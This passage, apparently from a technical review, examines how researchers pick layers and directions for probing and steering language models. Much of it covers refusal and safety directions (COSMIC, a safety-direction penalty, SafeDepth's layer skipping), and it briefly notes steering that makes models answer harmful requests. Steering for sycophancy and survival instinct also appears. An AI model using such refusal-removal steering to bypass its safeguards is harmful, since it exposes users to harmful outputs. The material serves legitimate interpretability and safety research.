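1. Collect 250 safe and 250 unsafe training prompts from one domain, such as finance or education.
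2. At each layer, compute the Fisher discriminant direction.
3. Project 100 validation prompts onto each direction and select the layer with the highest AUROC.
4. Train a logistic regression or an SVM on that layer's activations and use it to classify new prompts.

They tested this on four chat or base models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and on four text encoders, which turn a text into a vector without generating a reply. To check the choice of layer, they trained a logistic regression at every depth and compared the results on the test set. In every case they report, the selected layer was on the "optimal plateau", which they define as all the layers whose AUROC is within 0.015 of the maximum.

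That is less demanding than it sounds, because the plateaus can be very long. In Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC for prompts about human resources was 0.58 at the input but rounded to 0.98 or 0.99 at 21 of the 29 depths, so a layer chosen at random would usually have been on the plateau. On ToxiGen, a set of subtly hateful statements, AUROC peaked at 0.83 and was 0.82 or more at only four depths, so success there is less likely to be due to chance.

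The validation set is also small for this purpose. With 50 prompts in each class and a true AUROC of 0.98, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.014, almost as large as the plateau's margin. This hardly matters for a detector, since any layer on the plateau would do, but it could matter a great deal for an intervention. Layers where a probe works equally well may respond quite differently to editing, and validation AUROC gives no basis for choosing between them.

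The comparison also needs to include the input. For the encoder BERT-base, AUROC on the human-resources prompts was already 0.98 at the input and stayed between 0.97 and 0.98 at every later depth. No layer has combined the words into phrases or sentences at the input, so the words alone were enough to classify the prompts. The layer with the highest AUROC in such a model therefore can't reveal where the model represents safety.

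Ermellino and colleagues argue that their direction is causal as well as predictive. They took unsafe prompts that the probe had classified correctly, subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction $\hat w$ from the activations and passed the result back to the same probe. Nearly all the prompts changed to "safe", while random directions had almost no effect. Algebra guarantees this result. If the probe computes $w\cdot x+b$, the new score is

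$$w\cdot(x-\alpha\hat w)+b=(w\cdot x+b)-\alpha\|w\|,$$

so a large enough $\alpha$ will change any prompt's label. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to $w$ and leaves the score almost unchanged. Because the edited activations never went back into the language model, the test can't show whether the direction affects anything the model does.

### Choosing a layer by its effect on other layers

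Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, do run the model with the edited activations, but they don't read its replies. Many earlier methods chose a steering direction by looking for standard refusal phrases in the output, which fails if a model refuses in an unusual way. COSMIC chooses both the direction and its layer from internal activations:

1. Compute the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts at every layer, for each of the last five token positions. A model with 32 layers has 160 candidates.
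2. Find the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity. These layers are used only for measurement.
3. Add each candidate direction to the activations of harmless prompts, and separately remove it from those of harmful prompts.
4. At the measurement layers, calculate how closely the changed harmless prompts resemble ordinary harmful ones, and the reverse. Add the two cosine similarities and keep the candidate with the highest total.

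Siu and colleagues also exclude candidates from the last layers and any that greatly change the model's output on harmless prompts. They then steer at the layer the winning candidate came from.

Unlike a probe's accuracy, this score comes from intervening on the model. But the residual stream carries the added vector forward, so part of the change at the measurement layers can be the vector itself. This can make harmless activations resemble harmful ones even if the vector doesn't affect what the later layers compute. An activation can also move closer to the average activation for harmful prompts without the reply changing in the expected way.

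Choosing measurement layers by cosine similarity can also mislead, because the cosine between two raw activations depends partly on what all prompts have in common. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations are $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ at one layer, and $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ at another. The classes are two units apart at both layers, but the cosines are 0.98 and 0.60, so only the second layer would appear to separate them well. Siu and colleagues found unusually high similarities in Gemma-2-27B and suggested that a good refusal direction might be hard to extract there. A large shared component could produce the same high values without making the classes any harder to separate. Subtracting the overall average at each layer before computing the cosines would show whether a shared component was responsible.

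### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A researcher with two versions of a model, one safer than the other, can look for the layers where they differ. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, did this for models that became less safe after training on harmless reasoning problems. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Zhu and colleagues wanted to prevent this by penalising movement along a safety direction during training, so they needed to know which layers to apply the penalty to.

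They measured how much each layer's representations changed, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among a set of inputs in two models. For each layer they calculated

$$r_\ell=\frac{\text{CKA distance between the two models on harmful prompts}}{\text{CKA distance between the two models on harmless prompts}} .$$

A ratio above 1 means fine-tuning changed the layer more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Dividing by the change on harmless prompts removes the general effects of training. The ratio is unreliable in early layers, where both distances are close to zero.

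In the 3B model, the ratio peaked across layers 20 to 26 and reached 2.27 at layer 23. In the 7B model, the peak was lower, between 1.25 and 1.50 at layers 15 to 19, and the ratio fell below 1 from layer 21 on.

Zhu and colleagues then trained two linear probes at each layer. One classified prompts as harmful or harmless, and it remained about 98% accurate after fine-tuning. The other predicted whether the model would refuse. Before fine-tuning, it did better than always guessing the more common outcome, at least in the peak layers, but afterwards it did no better than that at any layer. The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, but a linear probe could no longer predict their refusals. The probes support this diagnosis better than they support the choice of layers, because the second probe failed at every layer, not just the peak ones.

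The full selection procedure includes a test of behaviour:

1. Start with the run of layers around the peak.
2. Train the model with the penalty on those layers and measure its safety.
3. If safety doesn't recover, check whether the hidden states still move along the safety direction in layers without a penalty.
4. If they do, extend the penalty to all neighbouring layers with a ratio above 1.

For the 7B model, the first choice of layers was enough, and the share of harmful requests fulfilled fell to 11.3%. In the 3B model, the penalty nearly eliminated movement in layers 20 to 26, but the later layers moved as much as before and the model remained unsafe. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 brought the rate back to 10.0%. In the 7B model, extending it beyond the region with ratios above 1 made the model less safe.

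The evidence comes from only two models, since the other models and the other training dataset that Zhu and colleagues tried didn't show the original problem. The criterion also requires a before-and-after pair, which someone trying to improve a single finished model doesn't have. The 3B result is still informative because the first selection was wrong even though the measurements were clear, and only a test of the model's behaviour revealed the mistake.

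Zhu and colleagues also selected a much smaller share of each model than LLM-VA did. They penalised 5 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B (18%) and 14 of the 36 in Qwen2.5-3B (39%), while Zhang and colleagues edited 64% and 83% of the sublayers in the same two models. The interventions differ, so each selection could suit its own purpose, but neither identifies a fixed set of "safety layers" that every method should change.

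## Whether the layers that read best are the layers to change

Zhang and colleagues choose sublayers using a score that includes probe accuracy. Other researchers choose a steering layer by probe accuracy alone. Both methods rely on the assumption that the layer where a property is easiest to read is also the best layer at which to change that property.

### Why reading and changing can come apart

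Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden state $h$ after layer $\ell$. Let $F_\ell(h)$ be the log-odds that the reply begins with "Sorry" rather than "Sure", as a function of that hidden state. For a small push,

$$F_\ell(h+\alpha v)-F_\ell(h)\;\approx\;\alpha\,v\cdot\nabla F_\ell(h).$$

A probe's accuracy depends on where the two classes lie along $v$, but the gradient $\nabla F_\ell$ depends on how the later layers use the hidden state, and the probe's training data contain no information about that.

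The difference is easiest to see after the last layer. If we ignore a final rescaling, the model scores each possible next token there by the dot product of $h$ with a vector $u$ for that token. Adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ therefore changes the log-odds of "Sorry" over "Sure" by $\alpha\,v\cdot(u_{\text{Sorry}}-u_{\text{Sure}})$. If $v$ is perpendicular to $u_{\text{Sorry}}-u_{\text{Sure}}$, the push does not change the odds between the two words, however well $v$ separates harmful from harmless prompts.

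A push can also come too late in a less extreme way, when the residual stream still contains plenty of information about harm but the layers that turn this information into a refusal have already run. After an early push, many layers still process the changed state, and they may write something that cancels the push or may not respond to the direction at all. The best layer is therefore probably somewhere in between, but this argument isn't enough to locate it.

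### Emotion directions in three multimodal models

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. At each layer they took the mean difference between emotional and neutral samples and removed its components along the two main axes of variation. They then added this direction during generation, scaled to 12% of the hidden state's length. A separate classifier estimated how likely the resulting text was to express the emotion. The table gives their results for joy in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

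| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Change with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

Probes worked best at layer 27, but steering there did no better than a random vector. Steering at layer 18 alone had an effect of 0.152, about seven times the 0.021 at layer 27. This ratio is imprecise because the two intervals overlap and the effect at layer 27 could be zero. Wang and colleagues emphasise a 26-fold gap, which compares steering at four layers (0.549) with steering at layer 27 alone. A sweep of all 28 layers, with 100 replies per setting, is better evidence than either ratio. The effect peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040), and was near zero in the first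 six layers and the last three.

Layer 27 is also the last layer, since the numbering starts at 0, so no later layer can act on the added vector. The result shows that the layer with the best probe can be useless for steering, but it is little help in choosing between middle layers.

Wang's team also judged layers in an unusual way, training probes on audio or images and testing them on text. Layer 27 had the highest average accuracy, but accuracy had already reached 95% of its peak at layer 20. Averaged over the emotions, steering worked best at layer 18 or 20, depending on the steering strength. So in this model, choosing the first layer with nearly maximal accuracy would have worked well.

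Across the three models, the best layers for reading were 27, 25 and 10, and the best for steering were 20, 15 and 19. Wang's team had decided that either of two results would count as a dissociation: a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers, or peaks at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second criterion. Their correlations were 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36, so layers with better probes tended to be somewhat better for steering. Comparing peaks ignores every layer except two, and a peak's position is unstable when the curve around it is flat.

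Wang and colleagues recommend steering in the middle-to-late part of any model, because their three best layers were between 48% and 74% of the way through. Three depths picked at random would fall within a range that narrow about 17% of the time. Steering four layers at once barely changed one of the models, MiniCPM-o-4.5 (+0.022, with an interval that includes zero), so the location of its best layer may be mostly noise.

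The best layer for refusal seems to vary more. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that, for a different kind of steering vector, it was layer 20 in a Qwen model, layer 10 in a Llama model and layer 8 in a Mistral model. In a 32-layer model, layers 8 and 10 would fall in the first third.

To explain their result, Wang's team converted the hidden states at each layer into scores for the next word. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 candidates only at layer 23, a few layers after steering was most effective. They suggest that steering works best once a representation is stable but before the model has committed to particular words, and they express this as

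$$\text{effect}(\ell)\;\propto\;\max(0,\;p_\ell-\theta)\,\cdot\,\max(0,\;L-\ell-\tau),$$

where $p_\ell$ is probe accuracy and $L$ is the last layer. The first factor requires readable information, and the second requires enough remaining layers to use it. The idea fits the gradient argument above, but the test of the formula was weak. For each model they chose $\theta$ and $\tau$ to match the peak, so two adjustable numbers had to predict one. The prediction was still nine layers off for MiniCPM-o-4.5.

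### Speaker traits in speech recognition

Speech recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to narrow these gaps by steering three recognisers with 24 layers each. When a recogniser processed recordings from the group with more errors, they pushed its hidden states towards those for the group with fewer. They then compared how well a probe could identify the group at each layer with how much steering at that layer reduced word errors.

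Probe accuracy was a good guide to which layers to steer for age in the speech model HuBERT, but not for speaker sex in the speech recogniser Whisper. In HuBERT, the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and steering effectiveness was 0.64 on one dataset and 0.51 on another. On the first dataset, the probe was most accurate at layer 13 and steering was most effective at layer 12. In Whisper, the correlation was 0.004 when steering with the mean difference and −0.29 when steering with the probe's own direction. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering with the mean difference was most effective at layer 23.

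Two features of the study make low correlations likely. Word errors fell by no more than 0.7 percentage points in any of the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues re-ran, so noise could easily change the ranking of layers. The probed property also differs from the outcome, since a recording whose hidden states resemble those of another group of speakers isn't necessarily easier to transcribe. In steering for refusal, the probed property and the outcome are more closely linked, especially with an answer vector.

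### Choosing layers by the discriminability index

The strongest evidence for the assumption uses a graded measure of separation instead of accuracy. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, compute the mean difference $v$ between examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't. They project each activation $a$ onto it:

$$\kappa_a=\frac{2\,(a-\mu)\cdot v}{\|v\|^2},$$

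where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two class averages. If $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the projections of the two classes, the discriminability index is

$$d'=\frac{\bigl|\operatorname{mean}(P^+)-\operatorname{mean}(P^-)\bigr|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\bigl(\operatorname{var}(P^+)+\operatorname{var}(P^-)\bigr)}} .$$

The projection puts the class averages at $+1$ and $-1$, so the numerator is always 2 and a higher $d'$ means less spread within the classes. Multiplying all the activations at a layer by a constant leaves $d'$ unchanged, so it avoids the scale problem of an SVM with a fixed $C$. If the projections are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, the best threshold has an accuracy of $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Values of 2, 4 and 8 for $d'$ then correspond to accuracies of 84%, 97.7% and 99.997%. The last two accuracies differ by only about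 2.3 percentage points, although $d'$ doubles.

Hundia's team computed $d'$ on the same examples that defined $v$, which inflates it. With $m$ independent examples per class and no real difference between the classes, $d'$ would still be about $\sqrt{2d_2/m}$, where $d_2$ is the effective dimension defined earlier. For $m=300$, $d'$ would be about 0.8 if $d_2$ is 100, and 5.2 if the activations vary equally along 4,096 axes. A layer could therefore rank higher just because its activations vary in more directions. Computing $d'$ on held-out examples would remove this bias.

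They tested the index on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B with multiple-choice questions about five behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct, corrigibility (accepting correction) and a preference for smaller, earlier rewards. A full search tried five steering strengths at each of the layers from 10 to 31, or 110 runs per behaviour. They measured how much of the best layer's benefit a selected layer achieved:

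$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{selected}-\text{unsteered}}{\text{best}-\text{unsteered}} .$$

Steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ recovered a median of 83%. When the researchers steered at each of the top three layers and kept the one that did best on validation questions, they recovered 97%, with 15 runs instead of 110. The second figure therefore depends on the validation results as well as $d'$.

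They repeated the test with free-form replies, which a language model scored for the behaviour and for fluency. Success now depended on which tokens they used to compute the vector.

| Tokens used | Highest $d'$ | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answer | 83% | 97% |
| Average over a free-form reply | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of a free-form reply | 33% | 90% |

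The row for the last prompt token is the closest to a typical safety probe, but the contrast came from system prompts that told the model to show a behaviour or its opposite, not from harmful and harmless requests. None of the five behaviours was refusal.

The medians also obscure some cases where steering at the highest-$d'$ layer worked poorly. For hallucination in Gemma, it raised the multiple-choice score from 0.32 to 0.72, while the best layer reached 0.96. For sycophancy in Llama, it lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.82. For hallucination in Llama's free-form replies, using the last prompt token, it reached only 0.44, while the best layer reached 0.97.

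The main results don't include a comparison with randomly chosen layers. This matters because the search covered only layers 10 to 31, which leaves out roughly the first and last quarters of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. Hundia's team excluded the other layers because earlier work had found them less responsive. If most of the remaining layers respond well once the strength is right, choosing among them at random would also recover much of the benefit.

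### A comparison with random layers

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, did include random layers. They steered five Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards six personality traits. One of their baselines ranks layers by the variance between the classes along the steering direction, divided by the total variance. For classes of equal size, this ratio is

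$$\frac{d'^2}{d'^2+4},$$

which always rises with $d'$, so on the same activations it gives the same ranking.

In three of the five models, steering a single random layer worked better than steering the single layer with the best separation. Averaged over the models, the probability of the desired answer was 75.3% without steering, 76.5% with steering at the best-separated layer and 76.6% with steering at a random layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering at the best-separated layer lowered the probability from 64.3% to 61.1%.

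Nguyen and colleagues propose a nearly opposite criterion. They take the difference between the two activations in each pair of contrasting examples and prefer layers where these differences vary widely from pair to pair. They prove that if this variation grows while the class averages stay fixed, their score rises and separation falls. Layers chosen this way averaged 78.0%, a small lead that counts against the view that tight, well-separated classes mark the best layer.

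Steering strength probably explains part of the disagreement with Hundia's results. Nguyen's team always added the raw mean difference once, whatever its length, so a good layer can look bad because the push was too weak or too strong. Hundia's team tried five strengths at each layer and kept the best. Nguyen's team also do not mention restricting themselves to the middle layers.

*Selective Steering* (2026) reports that choosing layers by separation worked better for changing safety behaviour. The method steers only at layers where the averages of the two contrasted classes have opposite signs. It was far more effective at making models answer harmful requests than steering a random half of the layers, which had almost no effect in the smaller models. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because every strategy used the steering setting that worked best for the separation-based one.

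### When a change at one layer fades

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence, and trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the hidden states. The probes were close to their best at layer 9. Yet adding the happiness probe's direction at a single layer near there didn't change the model's ratings, because the effect didn't last. Probes at later layers showed that predicted happiness rose where the researchers added the direction and returned to normal within a few layers. When they added it at every layer from 7 to 14, the change lasted to the output.

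They attribute the fading to self-repair by later layers. The residual stream allows another explanation. After $k$ more layers, the push has changed the hidden state by

$$\alpha v+\sum_j \Delta o_j ,$$

where $\Delta o_j$ is the resulting change in what later sublayer $j$ writes. In genuine repair, the sum on the right nearly cancels $\alpha v$. But the added vector could also survive intact while the later probe, which has its own weights $w$, no longer detects it because $w\cdot v$ is close to zero. Measuring the change along the original $v$ at each later layer would separate the two cases.

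Bigelow and colleagues did get a push at a single layer to work when they used a mean difference as the direction instead of the probe's weights. A failed push with a probe direction therefore doesn't prove that the layer is unsuitable.

Bourrel and colleagues found a similar fading effect in the speech recogniser Wav2Vec2. A push at layer 4 raised the share of male speakers' recordings that the next probe classified as female from 8% to 99.9%. By the final layer, the share was 40.6%, compared with 39.7% without the push, and word errors hadn't improved. In Whisper, a similar shift was still almost complete at the final layer, but word errors fell by only 0.24 percentage points.

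Researchers often steer several layers instead of one. Bajwa and Poesio select a block of five neighbouring layers by its measured effect on the model's output, because they found that the effect of a push extends over neighbouring layers. They choose the layer for detection separately, with a different metric. In Wang's experiment, steering four layers had 3.6 times the effect of steering layer 18 alone, close to the fourfold effect expected if four equally effective pushes added up. Steering more layers increases the total push, so a fair comparison should test several strengths for both single-layer and multi-layer steering.

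### Restoring one layer at a time

All the experiments so far added a vector. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) instead changed which layers a model runs, a more direct test of where refusal is computed. It studied FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B that saves computation by skipping some of layers 17 to 32 for some tokens. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the original model gave harmful responses to 8% of the requests and FlexiDepth to 42%.

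They then forced FlexiDepth to run one particular layer for every prompt token and left its other choices to the usual routing. The rate of harmful responses on the prompts for this test changed as follows.

| Layer restored during prompt processing | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| 18 | 21.9% |
| 20 | 21.9% |
| 23 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.0% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/32, so the test may have used as few as 32 prompts. With 32 prompts, the improvement would be one response at layer 23 and nine responses at each of layers 18 and 20.

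Harm was already easy to read at layer 16, before any of these layers, where a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 were on the harmful side of the probe's boundary at layer 20 and still received harmful answers. Restoring layers beyond 16 had effects ranging from zero to 28 percentage points, whereas it should have made little difference if readability determined where to intervene. This agrees with the earlier evidence that recognising harm and producing a refusal depend partly on different components.

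The test can't fully rank the layers, because the effect of restoring a layer also depends on how often FlexiDepth skipped it. A crucial layer that FlexiDepth nearly always ran would appear unimportant. Individual layers may also matter mainly for borderline prompts. In a stricter test that required two judges to agree, skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases and left the refusal in place in 170.

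When a layer was restored mattered as much as which layer it was. Restoring layer 18 only while the model wrote its reply left the rate at 50.0%. On a larger set, Li and Harris restored all the skipped layers during prompt processing. This cut harmful responses from 42% to 10% but raised refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts from 12% to 28%.

### The missing baseline in LLM-VA

F1 usually peaked when Zhang and colleagues edited between 30 and 60 of the highest-scoring sublayers. They ran a control for the directions, replacing the SVM normals with randomly rotated vectors, but did not compare the highest-scoring sublayers with a random set or one chosen by depth alone. It is therefore unclear whether choosing sublayers by score helps.

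Even with such a baseline, a difference would be hard to detect with sets as large as the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method selects 42 of 64 sublayers. A random set of 42 would include $42\times42/64$, or about 28, of them on average. The last 42 sublayers would probably include even more, since scores tend to rise with depth. Comparing sets of ten would be much more informative, because a random ten would include only one or two of the top ten.

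Fading is probably less of a problem for LLM-VA than for steering at a single layer. LLM-VA changes many sublayers and refits the vectors after each round, so if later sublayers cancel part of an edit, the next round can correct for it. This also makes the choice of any particular sublayer less important and harder to evaluate.

### How the results fit together

| Study | Property | Layers compared | Steering strength | Agreement between reading and steering |
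|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Emotions | All | Fixed share of hidden state's length | Correlations of 0.36 to 0.55; peaks 7 to 10 layers apart |
| Bourrel and colleagues | Speaker traits | All | Best of several | Correlations of −0.29 to 0.64 |
| Hundia and colleagues | Five behaviours | 10 to 31 | Tuned at each layer | Highest-$d'$ layer recovers a median of 83% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Personality traits | No stated limit | Fixed | Best-separated layer no better than random |

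Much of the apparent conflict comes from the range of layers tested. Very early layers are often poor for both reading and steering, which produces a positive correlation between the two over the full depth. The last layers can be excellent for reading but useless for steering, so the best layer for one may not be the best for the other. Hundia's team excluded all of the very early layers and, in Gemma, most of the last ones. A simple criterion has fewer ways to go badly wrong among the layers that remain.

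Probes also often can't identify a single best layer because of the long plateaus described earlier. Sadeghi and Becker found another plateau on PopQA, a set of factual questions. AUROC in their Llama and Qwen models stayed within 0.01 of its maximum from three eighths of the depth onwards.

Poor readability is therefore a good reason to leave a layer out, since a researcher can't extract a reliable direction there, but high readability alone is not enough reason to choose a layer. A reasonable procedure is to find where held-out accuracy levels off, exclude the last few layers, and take three or more candidates from the rest, including one near the start of the plateau. $d'$ on held-out prompts can help rank them. The researcher should then steer at each candidate with several strengths, compare the results with random layers from the same range, and measure both jailbreaks and over-refusals.

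If the goal is a permanent change to the weights, the final comparison between layers has to use the weight edit itself. Adding a vector shifts every hidden state by the same amount, while a weight edit changes a sublayer's output by an amount that depends on the input, so the best layers for one may not be the best for the other.

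## Whether the SVM normal is a good direction to push along

After choosing a layer, a researcher still has to choose a direction to push along. The SVM normal and the mean difference usually differ, and the one that separates two classes better may be worse at turning one class into the other.

### Filters and patterns

The same problem arises in brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on signals from many sensors and then inspect the weights to find out where the brain processes something. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed how this can mislead. They distinguish a pattern $a$ from a filter $w$:

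$$x=a\,s+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat s=w\cdot x .$$

The pattern describes how much a signal $s$ adds to each sensor reading in $x$. The filter is the set of weights that recovers the signal from the readings. A good filter also has to cancel the noise $\varepsilon$, so it can give a large weight to a sensor that contains no signal but helps subtract the noise.

In one simulation by Haufe and colleagues, two classes differed in their average on the first channel but not on the second. The best linear classifier gave the second channel twice as much weight as the first. This raised the correlation between the classifier's score and the class from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

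A linear probe is a filter, which means its weights extract a signal from the hidden state. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state. If the aim is to make a harmful prompt's hidden state resemble a harmless one's, the natural vector to add is the pattern, which describes how the hidden state changes with the signal.

### Four prompts with a shared disturbance

Suppose two harmless prompts have hidden states $(4,3)$ and $(-2,-3)$, and two harmful ones have $(2,3)$ and $(-4,-3)$. The second coordinate is a disturbance, such as the topic, which is 3 or −3 in both classes. The first coordinate is the second plus 1 for a harmless prompt, and the second minus 1 for a harmful one.

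Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes the disturbance. The hard-margin SVM does this with its solution $w=(1,-1)$, which gives both harmless prompts a score of 1 and both harmful ones a score of −1. The class averages are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so the mean difference is $(2,0)$. With the threshold at zero, the mean difference classifies only two of the four prompts correctly, because the disturbance is larger than the signal.

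Raising each harmful prompt's SVM score from −1 to 1 takes a push of $(1,-1)$ along the SVM normal or $(2,0)$ along the mean difference.

| Harmful prompt | After the push along the SVM normal | After the push along the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| $(2,3)$ | $(3,2)$ | $(4,3)$ |
| $(-4,-3)$ | $(-3,-4)$ | $(-2,-3)$ |

After either push, the SVM classifies both prompts as harmless. Pushing along the mean difference moves each prompt exactly onto the harmless prompt with the same disturbance. Pushing along the SVM normal is the shortest way to change the score by 2, but it also changes the second coordinate, on which the classes do not differ on average, and leaves both prompts at points unlike any in the data.

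Haufe and colleagues give a formula that converts a filter into a pattern. For a single signal, $a\propto\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data. Here,

$$\Sigma w=\begin{pmatrix}10&9\\9&9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the direction of the mean difference. Brain-imaging researchers apply this conversion to SVM weights, for example in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*.

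With more dimensions than prompts, converting an SVM normal may give nothing new. If every training prompt is a support vector of a hard-margin SVM without a bias, then $w\cdot h_i=y_i$ for all of them. With classes of equal size,

$$\Sigma w=\operatorname{Cov}(h,\,w\cdot h)=\operatorname{Cov}(h,y)=\tfrac12(\mu_+-\mu_-),$$

so the pattern is the mean difference, and the researcher could have computed it without an SVM.

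The mean difference also has weaknesses. It reflects every average difference between the classes, including differences in wording, and a few unusual prompts can tilt it, as the prompt at $(1,6)$ did in the earlier example.

The pattern also doesn't determine how later layers will respond. Like the SVM, these layers have to separate the signal from the disturbance, so they might compute the same difference between the two coordinates. A push of length 1 along the SVM normal would then change their result by 1.41, compared with 1 for a push of the same length along the mean difference. But the push along the SVM normal would also affect any component that uses the second coordinate for another purpose, so a fair comparison has to take side effects into account.

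### Reading and pushing at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker designed their study around such a comparison. They used the covariance-adjusted directions $w_\lambda$ introduced earlier, which correct for variation within the classes and approach the mean difference as $\lambda$ grows. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, and tried 13 values from $0.001\tau$ to $1000\tau$, plus the mean difference itself. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

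Each direction served both as a probe and for steering. For truthfulness, the probe had to tell true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The steering effect was the rise in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, the probe had to tell positive from negative restaurant and business reviews on Yelp. The steering effect was the rise in the log-odds that the model would continue "Overall, the experience was" with a positive word rather than a negative one.

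To measure side effects, they took 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and computed how much steering changed the model's probabilities for the next token:

$$K=\frac{1}{200}\sum_{x}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{before}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{after}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows the more they change. Sadeghi and Becker steered at six strengths and compared all directions at the same value of $K$, so no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more.

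In all six combinations of model and property, probing worked best near $\lambda=\tau$, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference.

A simple calculation accounts for most of this. Suppose that only the component of a push along the mean difference affects the behaviour. Then the effect of $w_\lambda$, relative to that of the mean difference, should be

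$$\frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\cos(w_\lambda,\Delta\mu),$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and the two $a$'s are the strengths at which the directions reach the same side effect. Near the best probe, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the fixed side effect allowed a push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Across the 14 directions, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.91 or higher in every combination.

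The table shows the effect of steering with the direction at $\lambda=\tau$, as a percentage of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For the last column, Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with the same text format for probing and steering.

| Property | Model | Predicted | Measured | Measured with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 38% | 21% | 29% |
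| Truthfulness | Qwen | 33% | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 33% | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 59% | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 63% | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 57% | 100% | 54% |

For truthfulness, the best probe was a weak steering direction, with 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect in the main experiment. For sentiment, the best probe (at $3\tau$ in Llama and Qwen) steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better.

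The sentiment result depended largely on which text the probe read. In the main experiment, the probe read the first 120 words of a review, while steering acted on a prompt with only the first 24. When the probe read the steering prompt instead, the direction at $\tau$ lost much of its effect, and the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma. The 130% for truthfulness in Gemma has a different cause. Matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19.

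Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the main comparison at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of 14. They compared the range of $\lambda$ that was best for probing with the range that was best for steering, counting every value within one standard error of the maximum. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the steering range was closer to the mean difference than the probing range was, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference had almost no effect on behaviour. The 60 results are not independent, since they come from neighbouring layers of three models and only two datasets.

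The study didn't include trained SVMs or any safety concept such as harm or refusal. An SVM normal can lie near either end of this range of directions, because a small $C$ or small activations move it towards the mean difference. The results are a reason to distrust an SVM normal far from the mean difference, but they can't show how well any particular normal would steer refusal.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

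One of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments comes closer to refusal. They asked models 4,000 factual questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. They computed directions between the questions a model never answered correctly in six attempts and those it answered correctly at least once. The models had declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions in the first group. The direction therefore mostly separated declining from answering, much like an answer vector, although the models declined for lack of knowledge rather than because the questions were harmful.

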